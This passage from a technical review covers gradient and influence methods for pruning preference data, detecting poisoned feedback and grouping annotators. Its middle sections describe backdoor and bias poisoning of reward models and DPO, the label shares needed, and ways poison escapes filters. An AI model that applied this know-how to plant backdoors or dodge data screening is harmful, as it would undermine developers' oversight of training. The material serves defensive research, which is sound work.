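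### Pruning and reweighting

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed the comparisons with the most harmful influence scores and retrained a one-billion-parameter reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and 100 validation pairs. Removing 10% of the comparisons worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data, but this gain was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons.

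They also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, and found it about as good as random selection at finding harmful comparisons. It was better than influence at finding helpful ones, and removing the 30% it ranked most helpful left the model performing at chance. Yang and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity on a small synthetic dataset, where it separated mislabelled points from correct ones more clearly than scores that used the Hessian.

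Pruning may achieve little because random errors do limited damage. Switching a random fraction ε of labels changes an answer's probability of winning from p to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. At ε = 0.16, a 90% preference falls to 77%, so the same answer still wins most of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained reward models. Randomly switching 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for one model, while another required 33%. Accuracy was less sensitive than the gap. Errors that all favor the same side don't cancel out, so pruning is more useful against a shared bias or a coordinated group.

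Labels that appear extremely helpful can also be poor training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by influence and continued Direct Preference Optimization on each third separately. Training on the most harmful third made the model worse on test comparisons, as expected. Training on the most helpful third lowered test loss at first, then raised it. Only the middle third produced steady improvement. The researchers' explanation is that annotators' judgements are subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want. On their account, the highest scores partly reflect quirks of the validation set. They also found that the same comparison can help one model and harm another.

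In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted 74,508 comparisons instead of removing any. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained nine-billion-parameter reward model and measured how each comparison's loss varied with the loss on a benchmark, RM-Bench. If the two tend to fall together, giving the comparison more weight should lower the benchmark loss. RM-Bench has an Easy part, in which the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, a Hard part, in which the incorrect answer is, and a Normal part, in which the styles match. Each comparison therefore received three scores, one for each part. The researchers chose weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They switched the labels of the 5.3% of comparisons whose weights came out negative.

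After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, while overall accuracy barely changed. As in the length test by Min and colleagues, the model mainly shifted in the direction set by the target.

This also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons where the model should prefer a proper answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which the annotator had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. These labels conflicted with a target that penalised length, so their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them were switched. Restoring their weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the improvement on Hard.

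Splitting the target into 15 parts, one for each combination of five subject areas and three difficulty levels, nearly eliminated the collapse. Accuracy on the affected comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, and Hard accuracy still rose by 10.2. However, performance on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target. The weights also worked on smaller and larger models from the same family, but had much less effect on a model from another family.

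### Several validation sets

A developer could build one validation set for each suspected viewpoint, give every comparison a profile made up of its influence scores on each set, and cluster the profiles. The closest published example is *Patterning in Practice*, though its profiles use parts of a benchmark as targets rather than groups of people. In that paper, 2,504 comparisons formed a cluster with identical profiles because the software had cut them off before the end of the prompt, which left the chosen and rejected answers identical.

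To score viewpoints this way, the developer has to know what they are and find people who hold them. A group that nobody suspects has no validation set, and its labels will stand out only if its preferences overlap with those of a group that has one. The groups that provide validation sets should also label the same comparisons, so that differences in subject matter don't affect the profiles.

If two groups make up the whole pool, their average gradients point in opposite directions, so a validation set from the second group adds no new information. In the painkiller example, every label's score on the minority's validation set is −3 times its score on the majority's. In general, validation sets from k groups that make up the whole pool provide at most k − 1 independent scores.

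There may be a simpler way to use the same validation sets. Zhang and colleagues approximate influence by training a copy of the model on the validation set and measuring how much better the copy predicts each label than the original does. With two viewpoints, the developer could train one copy on each viewpoint's validation set and assign every label to the copy that predicts it better. This resembles the federated method that groups people by how well different models fit their choices, and it needs no per-example gradients after the copies are trained.

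Either way, the result is a grouping of labels, and grouping people still requires data that links each label to its annotator. In the mixed pool of Alice's and Bob's labels, a detector as good as the one in the length test would flag about 34% of the labels from people who shared Alice's standard and 46% from people who shared Bob's. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 240 labels per person, if everyone judged a random sample of the same prompts and the detector's errors were independent.

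## Detecting poisoned feedback

Attacks on preference data usually aim either to plant a backdoor or to shift what the reward model rewards in general, for example by making it penalize unsafe answers less. A backdoor makes the finished model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and leaves its other answers unchanged. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger, so the training data may offer a better chance of finding it.

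### How much poison is enough

The share of poisoned data that an attack needs depends on the stage of training. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews earlier results. In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned instructions to make a model fail whenever a prompt mentioned a certain politician. In 2025, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, and the effects survived later training on human preferences.

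*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) has the latest figures for comparisons. The researchers tested a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. With Direct Preference Optimization, switching 1.5% of the labels made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with 92.8% of triggered requests, and switching 2% raised this to 100%. Reward models were more resistant. Switching 5% of their training labels had almost no effect on the final language model.

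Larger models lost that resistance when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) used in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The earlier poison alone also had almost no effect after clean preference training. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were harmless.

Broad attacks can need even less poisoned data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. In the February 2026 version of their results, switching a chosen 0.5% of the labels, about 510, reduced a one-billion-parameter model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 83.1 but barely changed its score for ordinary conversation. Switching the same number of labels at random did not reduce the safety score, so the damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

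### When poison shows up in gradients

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that if scores are linear in known features, switching a comparison's label changes its gradient by a fixed vector. In the painkiller example, switching a cautious label to a direct one adds exactly z to the gradient, whatever the model currently predicts.

An attacker's total push on the model is the sum of these changes. If 600 of them have length one, their sum has length 600 when they all point the same way, but only about 24 when they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel out. An attack that succeeds with few labels therefore probably uses gradients that point in similar directions. If honest annotators rarely push the model that way, these gradients form a tight cluster.

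A broad attack can work without forming a tight cluster, though. Suppose each of the 600 changes has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction the attacker wants and is otherwise random. Their sum still reaches 120 in that direction, but any two changes have a similarity of only about 0.04. Unrelated comparisons could easily look that similar. Very small attacks are also hard to find by clustering, because an algorithm that finds the main divisions in 100,000 comparisons is unlikely to separate out ten of them.

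Memorisation can make poisoned choices hard to detect, just as it can a minority's choices. If a reward model gives a poisoned choice a probability of 0.99 and an honest but surprising choice a probability of 0.30, the honest choice's gradient is 70 times as long, provided the two answers in each pair differ by the same amount. A method based on finding long gradients would therefore flag the honest choice rather than the poisoned one.

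Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this problem with image classifiers in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). They added 150 handwritten digits to 10,000 photographs, then asked which training images most influenced the classifier's predictions on other digits. The 150 digits should have ranked highest, but standard influence methods consistently failed to rank them highly because the classifier had already learned them well. Scaling each gradient to length one removed the penalty for low loss and improved the rankings by up to a factor of 25 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

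### Filters that look for unusual gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, which clusters per-example gradients before training. It takes the gradient of the language model's output layer, keeps only the broad patterns, and compresses the result to 32 numbers. It then divides the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a small part of the data.

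In tests on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples and deleted almost no clean ones. CUBE, an earlier filter that clusters the model's internal activity instead of its gradients, found all the poisoned examples, but between 46% and 86% of the examples it deleted were clean.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, also ran both filters on the same four datasets without any poison. GraCeFul still deleted an average of 21% of each dataset, and 48% of one, about 1,600 examples. It always splits the data into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, even if nobody has attacked the data. GraCeFul also did badly when more than half the examples were poisoned, because the smaller cluster was then the clean one.

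GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, scores each example separately. It treats the output layer's gradient as a matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The 16 largest values, divided by their sum, give proportions p₁ to p₁₆. The score is their normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

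H is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because they teach the model both a normal task and a response to the trigger. The filter looks for a gap between low and high scores and deletes every example above it.

With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests. On three datasets, at most about 5% of the examples it deleted were clean. On the fourth, WebQA, it deleted 340 poisoned examples and roughly 250 to 300 clean ones. When none of the data was poisoned, it kept 97% on average. GradSentry also found every poisoned example in attacks that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it, although they tested only their own attacks on question-answering data.

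These tests were favourable to gradient methods because every poisoned answer ended with the same malicious sentence. A search for repeated sentences might have worked as well. An attacker who only switches preference labels leaves the answers unchanged, so there may be no repeated text to find.

GradSentry's default version also can't be applied to a reward model. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, but a reward model's scoring layer has only one row. The gradient of a single row has only one non-zero singular value, so H is always zero. A developer would have to use another layer. In a test on a language model, several late layers worked almost as well as the output layer, but with some middle layers the filter flagged the entire dataset.

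### Tracing a known bad output

A developer who has already seen the model misbehave can look for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called representation gradient tracing. It computes how the model's internal activity, rather than each parameter, should change to make the recorded answer more likely.

The method represents each training example by concatenating two vectors. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. The method represents the bad output the same way and ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to it.

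Li and colleagues planted 250 backdoor examples among 5,000 instructions and examined the 250 top-ranked examples for each bad output. With the new method, more than 99% of these were poisoned on average. With seven methods based on parameter gradients, between 4% and 8% were poisoned, while random selection would give 5%. These seven methods did better at tracing factual errors and openly harmful training examples, but still performed much worse than the new method.

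Part of this advantage may come from the trigger, which was in the prompt for every bad output and could affect the internal activity at the end of the prompt. A developer who knew the trigger could search the training data for it, so the method would be more useful when the developer has a bad output but doesn't know which part of the prompt caused it.

Li and colleagues' method would also need changes to work on comparisons. A reward model computes its score as wᵀh, where h is the internal activity that feeds the scoring layer, so the score's gradient with respect to h is w for every answer. At that layer, the gradient of the loss therefore varies only with the residual and whether the annotator chose the answer. Gradients at an earlier layer could be more informative, but Li and colleagues tested only language models trained on instructions.

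Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, FIT, can also search for the bad output. It checks a set of predictions the developer is worried about, flags any that depend on an unusual number of highly influential training examples, and then removes those examples. In tests on images, speech and text, the underlying influence score often found all the poison without flagging any clean examples. The tests used classifiers rather than reward models, and the developer still has to include an affected input among those checked.

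The table summarises the detection results. "Clean share" is the percentage of flagged examples that were clean.

| Method | Training data | Poisoned share | Poison found | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraCeFul | Question answering | 10% | 87–100% | Near 0% |
| CUBE | Question answering | 10% | 100% | 46–86% |
| GradSentry | Question answering | 10% | 100% | Up to 5%; 42–46% on WebQA |
| Representation gradient tracing, top 250 | Instructions | 5% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
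| Parameter gradients, top 250 | Instructions | 5% | 4–8% | 92–96% |

None of these results comes from comparisons. The closest evidence for comparisons comes from Min and colleagues, who detected planted length and sycophancy biases. Their method needed a validation set built for each bias and produced many more false alarms.

### Safety features in a reward model

Shi and colleagues did use comparisons. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o which of these concerned safety, and kept 32.

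Each comparison then received a score equal to the activity of safe features minus that of unsafe features in the chosen answer, minus the same difference for the rejected answer, adjusted for length. A low score suggests that the annotator preferred the less safe answer. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retraining raised the one-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after removing 4% at random.

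This shows that the features can identify comparisons that make a reward model less safe. It doesn't show how well they would detect an attack, because Shi and colleagues did not plant poisoned comparisons and then search for them. They also found that removing more than 4% brought no further improvement, which they attribute to losing rare but informative cases. An annotator who sincerely dislikes unnecessary warnings could easily receive low scores, and filtering would then remove their labels along with any attacker's.

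### The same labels from a minority and from attackers

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same 20 comparisons, including ten about medicines. On the medical comparisons, 90 annotators always choose the cautious answer and ten always choose the direct one. Everyone agrees on the other comparisons. The ten annotators who chose direct answers might be nurses who find the warnings in the cautious answers useless in their work, or accounts controlled by one person who wants the model to stop warning patients.

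The recorded data, gradients, influence scores and clusters are the same in both cases. A filter that deletes the smaller cluster removes all 100 labels favoring direct answers, so the data used for retraining contain no evidence that anyone prefers them.

A more sophisticated filter that uses only these data would have the same problem. If it catches the attackers 95% of the time, it also deletes the nurses' labels 95% of the time. If one in 20 such clusters came from attackers, 19 out of 20 deletions would remove a sincere group's labels.

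Triggers don't necessarily distinguish the two cases either. Abbas and colleagues tied toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. When just 1% of the training data was poisoned, a one-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect but not towards the same prompts in standard American English. They didn't test a filter, but one that removed examples in this dialect could also remove honest contributions from people who write in it.

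FIT reduces this risk by removing only examples that contribute to a suspicious output. If the output is code with a security flaw, the nurses' labels about painkillers should have little influence on it and would probably stay in the dataset. But FIT would remove them if the suspicious output were a direct answer about painkillers.

### Evidence beyond the labels

An annotator's history can help distinguish the two groups, but only if it contains more than the same preference repeated. If the cluster suggests a possible trigger phrase, the developer could ask each suspected annotator to judge several comparisons both with and without it. A nurse who chooses the direct answer 90% of the time in both versions would change her choice between versions in about 18% of the comparisons. An attacker who follows the trigger equally reliably would change in about 82%. Ten comparisons per person, each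 judged in both versions, would usually be enough to tell them apart.

Some phrases should change people's choices, however. A prompt that mentions a child may call for more caution about medicines, and annotators should respond to that. The test is also useless against an attacker who consistently expresses the minority's view but casts ten votes instead of one. The developer can detect this only by checking who controls the accounts. Sign-up times and payment details may help, although ten nurses recruited through the same hospital might also register on the same afternoon. If a vendor supplied the annotators, the developer may have to ask the vendor for these records.

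Trusted reference labels work best when almost nobody could sincerely hold the attacker's preference. Few people want insecure code, so a small set of expert judgements could expose labels that reward it. Reference labels wouldn't help with the painkiller question, because the nurses and the attackers would get the same scores whichever answer the experts preferred.

The developer could use reference labels to estimate how common a preference is instead of deciding which answer is right. This means recruiting a separate sample from the same population and verifying each person's identity. If 10% of that population prefers direct answers, the chance that a sample of 100 includes nobody with that preference is less than one in 30,000, so finding nobody would be strong evidence that the cluster doesn't reflect a real minority of that size. If three people in the sample preferred direct answers,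 an attacker might have inflated a real minority. The developer could detect the inflation from the sample but couldn't tell which accounts were responsible.

Human reviewers can read the examples in a cluster and notice a repeated phrase or a security flaw that a gradient doesn't show. For WebQA, GradSentry would give them about 600 examples to read, which is manageable. Representation gradient tracing can help reviewers by highlighting the individual words in a training example that contributed most to a bad output. GPT-4o could help interpret the features in SAFER, since its ratings of their relevance to safety exactly matched human ratings in more than 80% of cases.

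Reviewers can't tell from the answers alone why someone preferred them, and reviewers who share the majority's views may mistake an unfamiliar preference for sabotage. A reviewer from the suspected group could explain why a nurse might want a shorter answer. The developer could also train one reward model with the cluster and one without it, then compare the behaviour they reward. If including the cluster leads to insecure code, the developer can remove the cluster without establishing anyone's motives. If it only makes medical answers more direct, the developer needs to check that the accounts belong to different people and decide whose preferences the model should follow.

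## Studies of real annotators whose labels are linked

In most of the experiments so far, researchers simulated the annotator groups or planted the differences between them. Studies of real annotators need labels linked to the people who gave them. The clearest example is a statistics paper, *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2011), which used the gradients of a Bradley-Terry model to find groups of judges with different tastes.

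### Bradley-Terry trees

In their main example, 192 people aged 15 to 77 looked at photographs of the six finalists in a German television modelling contest. Each person saw all 15 possible pairs and chose the more attractive woman in each. The researchers also recorded everyone's age, gender and answers to three questions about the show. Their method then builds a tree of groups:

1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's choices. With six contestants it has five free parameters, because only the gaps between scores matter.
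2. Add up the gradients of each person's 15 comparisons. Strobl and colleagues use the gradient of the log-probability, which is the loss gradient with its sign reversed. Each entry is then the number of times the person chose a contestant minus the number the model predicted. If the model expects three wins for a contestant and the person chooses her once, the entry is −2.
3. Put the people in order of a trait, such as age, and add their gradients together one person at a time. The gradients of the whole sample sum to zero, so this running sum starts and ends at zero. If age doesn't matter, the sum wanders at random in between. If younger people prefer a contestant more than older people do, it climbs and then falls, with a peak at the age where tastes change.
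4. Test whether the sum drifts further from zero than chance would explain, after rescaling it by the covariance of people's gradients. For a yes/no trait, the test compares the total for each answer instead.
5. Split the sample on the trait with the strongest evidence, at the point where two separate models fit best.
6. Repeat within each part until no trait gives a significant result or too few people remain.

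Testing another trait requires no new model, because each person's gradient stays the same and only the order changes.

Age produced the strongest evidence in the full sample (p = 0.0008, corrected for testing five traits), followed by whether people had regularly watched the season (p = 0.007). The first split separated people over 52 from the rest. The tree then divided the younger people into regular viewers, male non-viewers and female non-viewers, making four groups. According to the groups' models, people over 52 would choose one finalist over the eventual winner about 19% of the time, compared with 44% for the younger female non-viewers.

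Nobody knows the true groups in this sample, so the result shows that taste varied with age but not how accurately the tree placed each person. In a second example, the tree split 303 business students into five groups by language skills and field of study, based on their choices between six foreign universities. An earlier analysis of the same data with a different kind of model had included all of those traits, which offers some corroboration.

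### What language-model data lack

Everyone in the contest study judged the same 15 pairs, so two people's gradients could differ only because their choices did. People who annotate language-model responses usually see different prompts. In PRISM, the topics people chose varied with age, so the running sum could drift simply because the reward model makes errors on the topics older people chose.

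The test is also hard to apply to models with many parameters, because it needs the covariance between every pair of gradient entries. Data from 192 people are enough to estimate these covariances for five parameters. Min and colleagues' LoRA reward model has 42 million entries per gradient, but the centred gradients of 1,500 annotators span at most 1,499 directions. A developer would have to compress each annotator's gradient to perhaps ten or twenty numbers, or train only a small scoring layer on a few fixed features. Either could discard the direction in which the annotators disagree.

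The tree can also find only groups that the recorded traits describe, and no survey records whether an annotator intends to sabotage the data. Sign-up dates could partly make up for this. If a developer ordered annotators by date, a batch of accounts opened by one person might appear as a sudden climb in the running sum, but any group recruited together might produce the same pattern.

### The datasets available now

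*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. The table compares the main candidates, along with two datasets that lack annotator identifiers. Each average is the dataset's total divided by its number of annotators.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per person | Overlap between annotators | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
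| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 rated sets of answers | Very little, as people write their own prompts | Identifier, demographics, stated values |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | About 73 comparisons | At least ten people judged each of about 2,600 sets of answers | Identifier, country, age, gender, ethnicity |
| MultiPref | 227 | About 184 comparisons | Four people judged each pair | Identifier, expert or ordinary crowdworker |
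| HelpSteer2 | Not identified | Unknown | Three to five people judged each pair | None |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | About 115 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

PRISM has the richest profiles but is poorly suited to averaging gradients. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* explains that each participant rated up to four models' answers to an opening prompt, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model and rated two of its answers at each turn. The average person wrote only about five opening prompts. The later answers came from a single model, so they were more alike and their ratings differed less. Because each person wrote so few prompts and hardly anyone else judged them, an average over them would mostly reflect the person's topics. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal corrections brought no reliable improvement on PRISM's actual choices.

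MultiPref has far more labels per person, with an average of 184. That is close to the 200 needed in the painkiller example when only one comparison in twenty involved the dispute. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. However, two annotators share only two or three comparisons on average, so most of the evidence about any two people still comes from different prompts. Keeping one label per pair to imitate ordinary data collection, as *ResponseRank* does, also reduces the average to about 46 labels per person.

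HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treated each label's position in the list (first, second and so on) as if it were a person. The six positions had different scoring patterns, which the researchers took as a sign that the substitute was useful. But the later positions exist only for pairs that received extra labels, and that alone could make them look different. A position can also mix labels from many people, so its average gradient is weak evidence of any one person's values.

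Community Alignment looks like the best candidate because it has annotator identifiers, traits and a sizeable set of shared comparisons. If the labels on those comparisons were spread evenly, each annotator would have at least eight. That would be nearly enough in the painkiller example if every label concerned the disputed issue, but far too few if only some did.

### Answers too similar to reveal a disagreement

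In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who created Community Alignment, also found that language models' answers express a narrow range of values, a problem that more labels can't solve. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking each to choose between answers written to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on individual self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

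Developers usually build comparisons by sampling several answers independently. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets sampled this way included an answer expressing traditional values. If neither answer in a pair expresses these values, the gradient has no component in the direction that represents them, and we can't infer the annotator's attitude to tradition from the label. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn these values from PRISM's answers for the same reason.

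Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets of four containing a traditional answer to 60%, and Community Alignment uses answers produced this way. This change would probably help a gradient method more than any improvement to the clustering algorithm.

The survey also casts doubt on whether real annotators form separate groups. In every country, people's scores on the two value dimensions had a single peak near the middle, with many people some distance from it on each side. K-means would divide such a population into as many clusters as the developer requested, but the boundaries would be arbitrary. Each score came from only about seven choices, so random variation could have merged two moderately different groups into one peak, but it would not have hidden two groups that nearly always chose opposite answers. For a population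 like this, a position along each direction of disagreement describes an annotator better than cluster membership does.

### What the disagreements are about

*Diverging Preferences* found that annotators disagreed on which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A disagreement can have more than one cause.

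| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
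| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is good on what annotators disagreed about but weaker on why, because they inferred the causes from the answers and agreed with each other only moderately about them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). The table also doesn't show whether the same people always prefer short answers. Someone might want a short recipe but detailed medical advice, and then there would be no stable subgroup to find.

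If these proportions are typical, the first clusters in real annotators' gradients would probably reflect length and formatting. A developer looking for differences in moral or political values would have to remove those effects first. PRISM reduces the problem by instructing models to keep their answers to 50 words.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Some of the disagreement may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in PRISM who had rated nearly the same thing twice. Of 683 such cases, 136 had ratings at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 showed no real preference and that in another 14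 the person had formed an opinion on the spot.

They then studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentage. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would therefore raise the average harm rating as well as reduce noise.

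This pattern has at least two innocent explanations. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And people who answer partly at random have average ratings closer to the middle of the scale, which makes them look more permissive than people who consistently see harm. The coin-flipping annotator in the painkiller example resembled the minority for the same reason.

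Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a Bradley-Terry tree that used those traits would probably miss these annotators. A developer who wanted to find them would need to repeat questions. PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts rather than comparisons, so the 18.6% figure may not apply to reward-model data.

### Mixture models

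When no traits are on record, Strobl and colleagues recommend latent-class models, which infer groups from the choices alone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this idea to language models by fitting a mixture of reward models with expectation-maximisation. With linked data, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with several reward models that differ from one another.
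2. Calculate how probable each annotator's choices are under each model, and convert this into probabilities of belonging to each group.
3. Retrain every model, weighting each person's comparisons by the probability that the person belongs to its group.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.

Suppose the majority's model in the painkiller example gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.9, and the minority's model gives it 0.1. Each cautious choice then multiplies the odds that the annotator belongs to the majority by nine, and each direct choice divides them by nine. Eight cautious choices and two direct ones multiply the odds by 9⁶, or about 530,000. This calculation uses only the balance between cautious and direct choices, which also determines the annotator's average gradient, so gradients have no advantage over a mixture model on a single question.

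The main advantage of gradient methods over a mixture of reward models on varied questions is that they need only one trained model. A mixture needs one model per group, retrained over several rounds, and the developer must choose the number of groups in advance. However, each model in the mixture can adapt to its own group, while a gradient describes every annotator relative to a single model fitted to all the groups. The two methods could be combined by using gradients to find the starting groups for the mixture.

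After finding the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated a small experiment from that work, in which most simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the annotators before the method served it roughly as well as the majority, because smaller groups supplied too little data to train a good reward model of their own.

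Mukherjee and colleagues respond by training one set of features on everyone's data and giving each group its own weights on those features. Their method assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group. On film reviews, a minority of 1% received an average score of 0.69 with shared features and 0.59 without them. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81. On school maths problems, shared features helped when the minority was 10% or smaller but did slightly worse at 15% and 20%. A developer who found a tiny subgroup through gradients would face the same shortage of data when deciding what to do with that subgroup.

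### Reliability weights

Another family of methods gives each annotator a reliability score and trusts their labels accordingly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every comparison has one "noise-free" preference, which annotator k records correctly with probability η. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the chance that the label is correct is:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

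The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. Training then gives weight w to each label's recorded choice and 1 − w to the opposite choice. A label with a very low w therefore pushes the model away from what the annotator chose.

Applying these updates repeatedly to the painkiller example shows what happens to a minority. Each step uses all the data, and everyone starts at 0.90, the value Cao and colleagues prefer.

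| | Start | After the values settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of the cautious answer | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of a majority member | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reliability of a minority member | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The minority's direct choices count almost entirely as votes for the cautious answer. The method is working as intended, because it assumes that each comparison has one correct preference and so treats any lasting disagreement with that preference as error. The effect is much weaker when the minority agrees with everyone else on most questions. If only one comparison in twenty concerns the dispute, a minority member's reliability might stay near 0.95, and a direct choice would keep a weight of about 0.89 while the model's prediction remained at 0.70.

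The scores could still help to find subgroups if the developer interpreted them differently. An annotator who chose at random would end up with a reliability of 0.5. One with a reliability near zero consistently chooses the opposite answer, which takes as much attention as choosing the expected one. Such an annotator may hold a minority view, have misunderstood the instructions or be an attacker, but is unlikely to be careless.

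Cao and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref's 227 annotators. The method rated most as highly reliable and largely discounted the labels of a minority. Training Llama-3-8B this way raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, from 39% to 44%. That judge applies a single standard, so the test can't show whether the discounted annotators were wrong or merely different. In controlled tests, Cao and colleagues added artificial noise to the labels and found that the estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability, but they did not add a group with different values.

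Huang and colleagues estimated reliability on the same dataset with a more detailed model, which estimates how often each annotator chooses each answer or a tie for every possible true preference. They found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people with very few labels. Some annotators in MultiPref may therefore seem unreliable because they gave too few labels to be measured well, rather than because they are careless or unusual. An annotator's average gradient would have the same weakness, since averages over a few comparisons are the most likely to be extreme.

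Their method also increased the share of MultiPref comparisons treated as ties from 12% to 29%, then removed those comparisons from training. This filter may well remove noise, and it improved most of their benchmark results. But it could also remove many of the comparisons on which groups of annotators disagree, so a developer should look for subgroups before filtering this way.

### A test that existing data would allow

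No AI company appears to have published work that uses reward-model gradients to group or screen its own annotators. This is only weak evidence that none do, since a company that screened its contractors this way would have good reason not to tell them. Companies also hold records that public datasets lack, such as vendor batches, payment details and the order in which people worked.

Outside researchers could run a first test on MultiPref. They would train a reward model on part of the data and compute a gradient for each label in the rest. From each gradient, they would subtract the average for the four people who judged that pair. They could then average the results for each annotator, cluster the annotators, and check whether the clusters match the division between experts and ordinary crowdworkers. Each expert judges pairs from a particular field, so the clusters could reflect prompt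 topics rather than preferences. To check for this, the researchers would also need a baseline that clusters annotators by the text of their prompts. If experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences, even a perfect method would fail the test.

Researchers could use Community Alignment for a closer equivalent of the contest study. They could take the sets of answers that at least ten people judged, compress the gradients to a few numbers, and test whether the running sum of those numbers drifts with annotators' age or differs between countries. Running the same test on the recorded choices alone would show whether the reward model had added any information.

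## How well attribution scores match retraining

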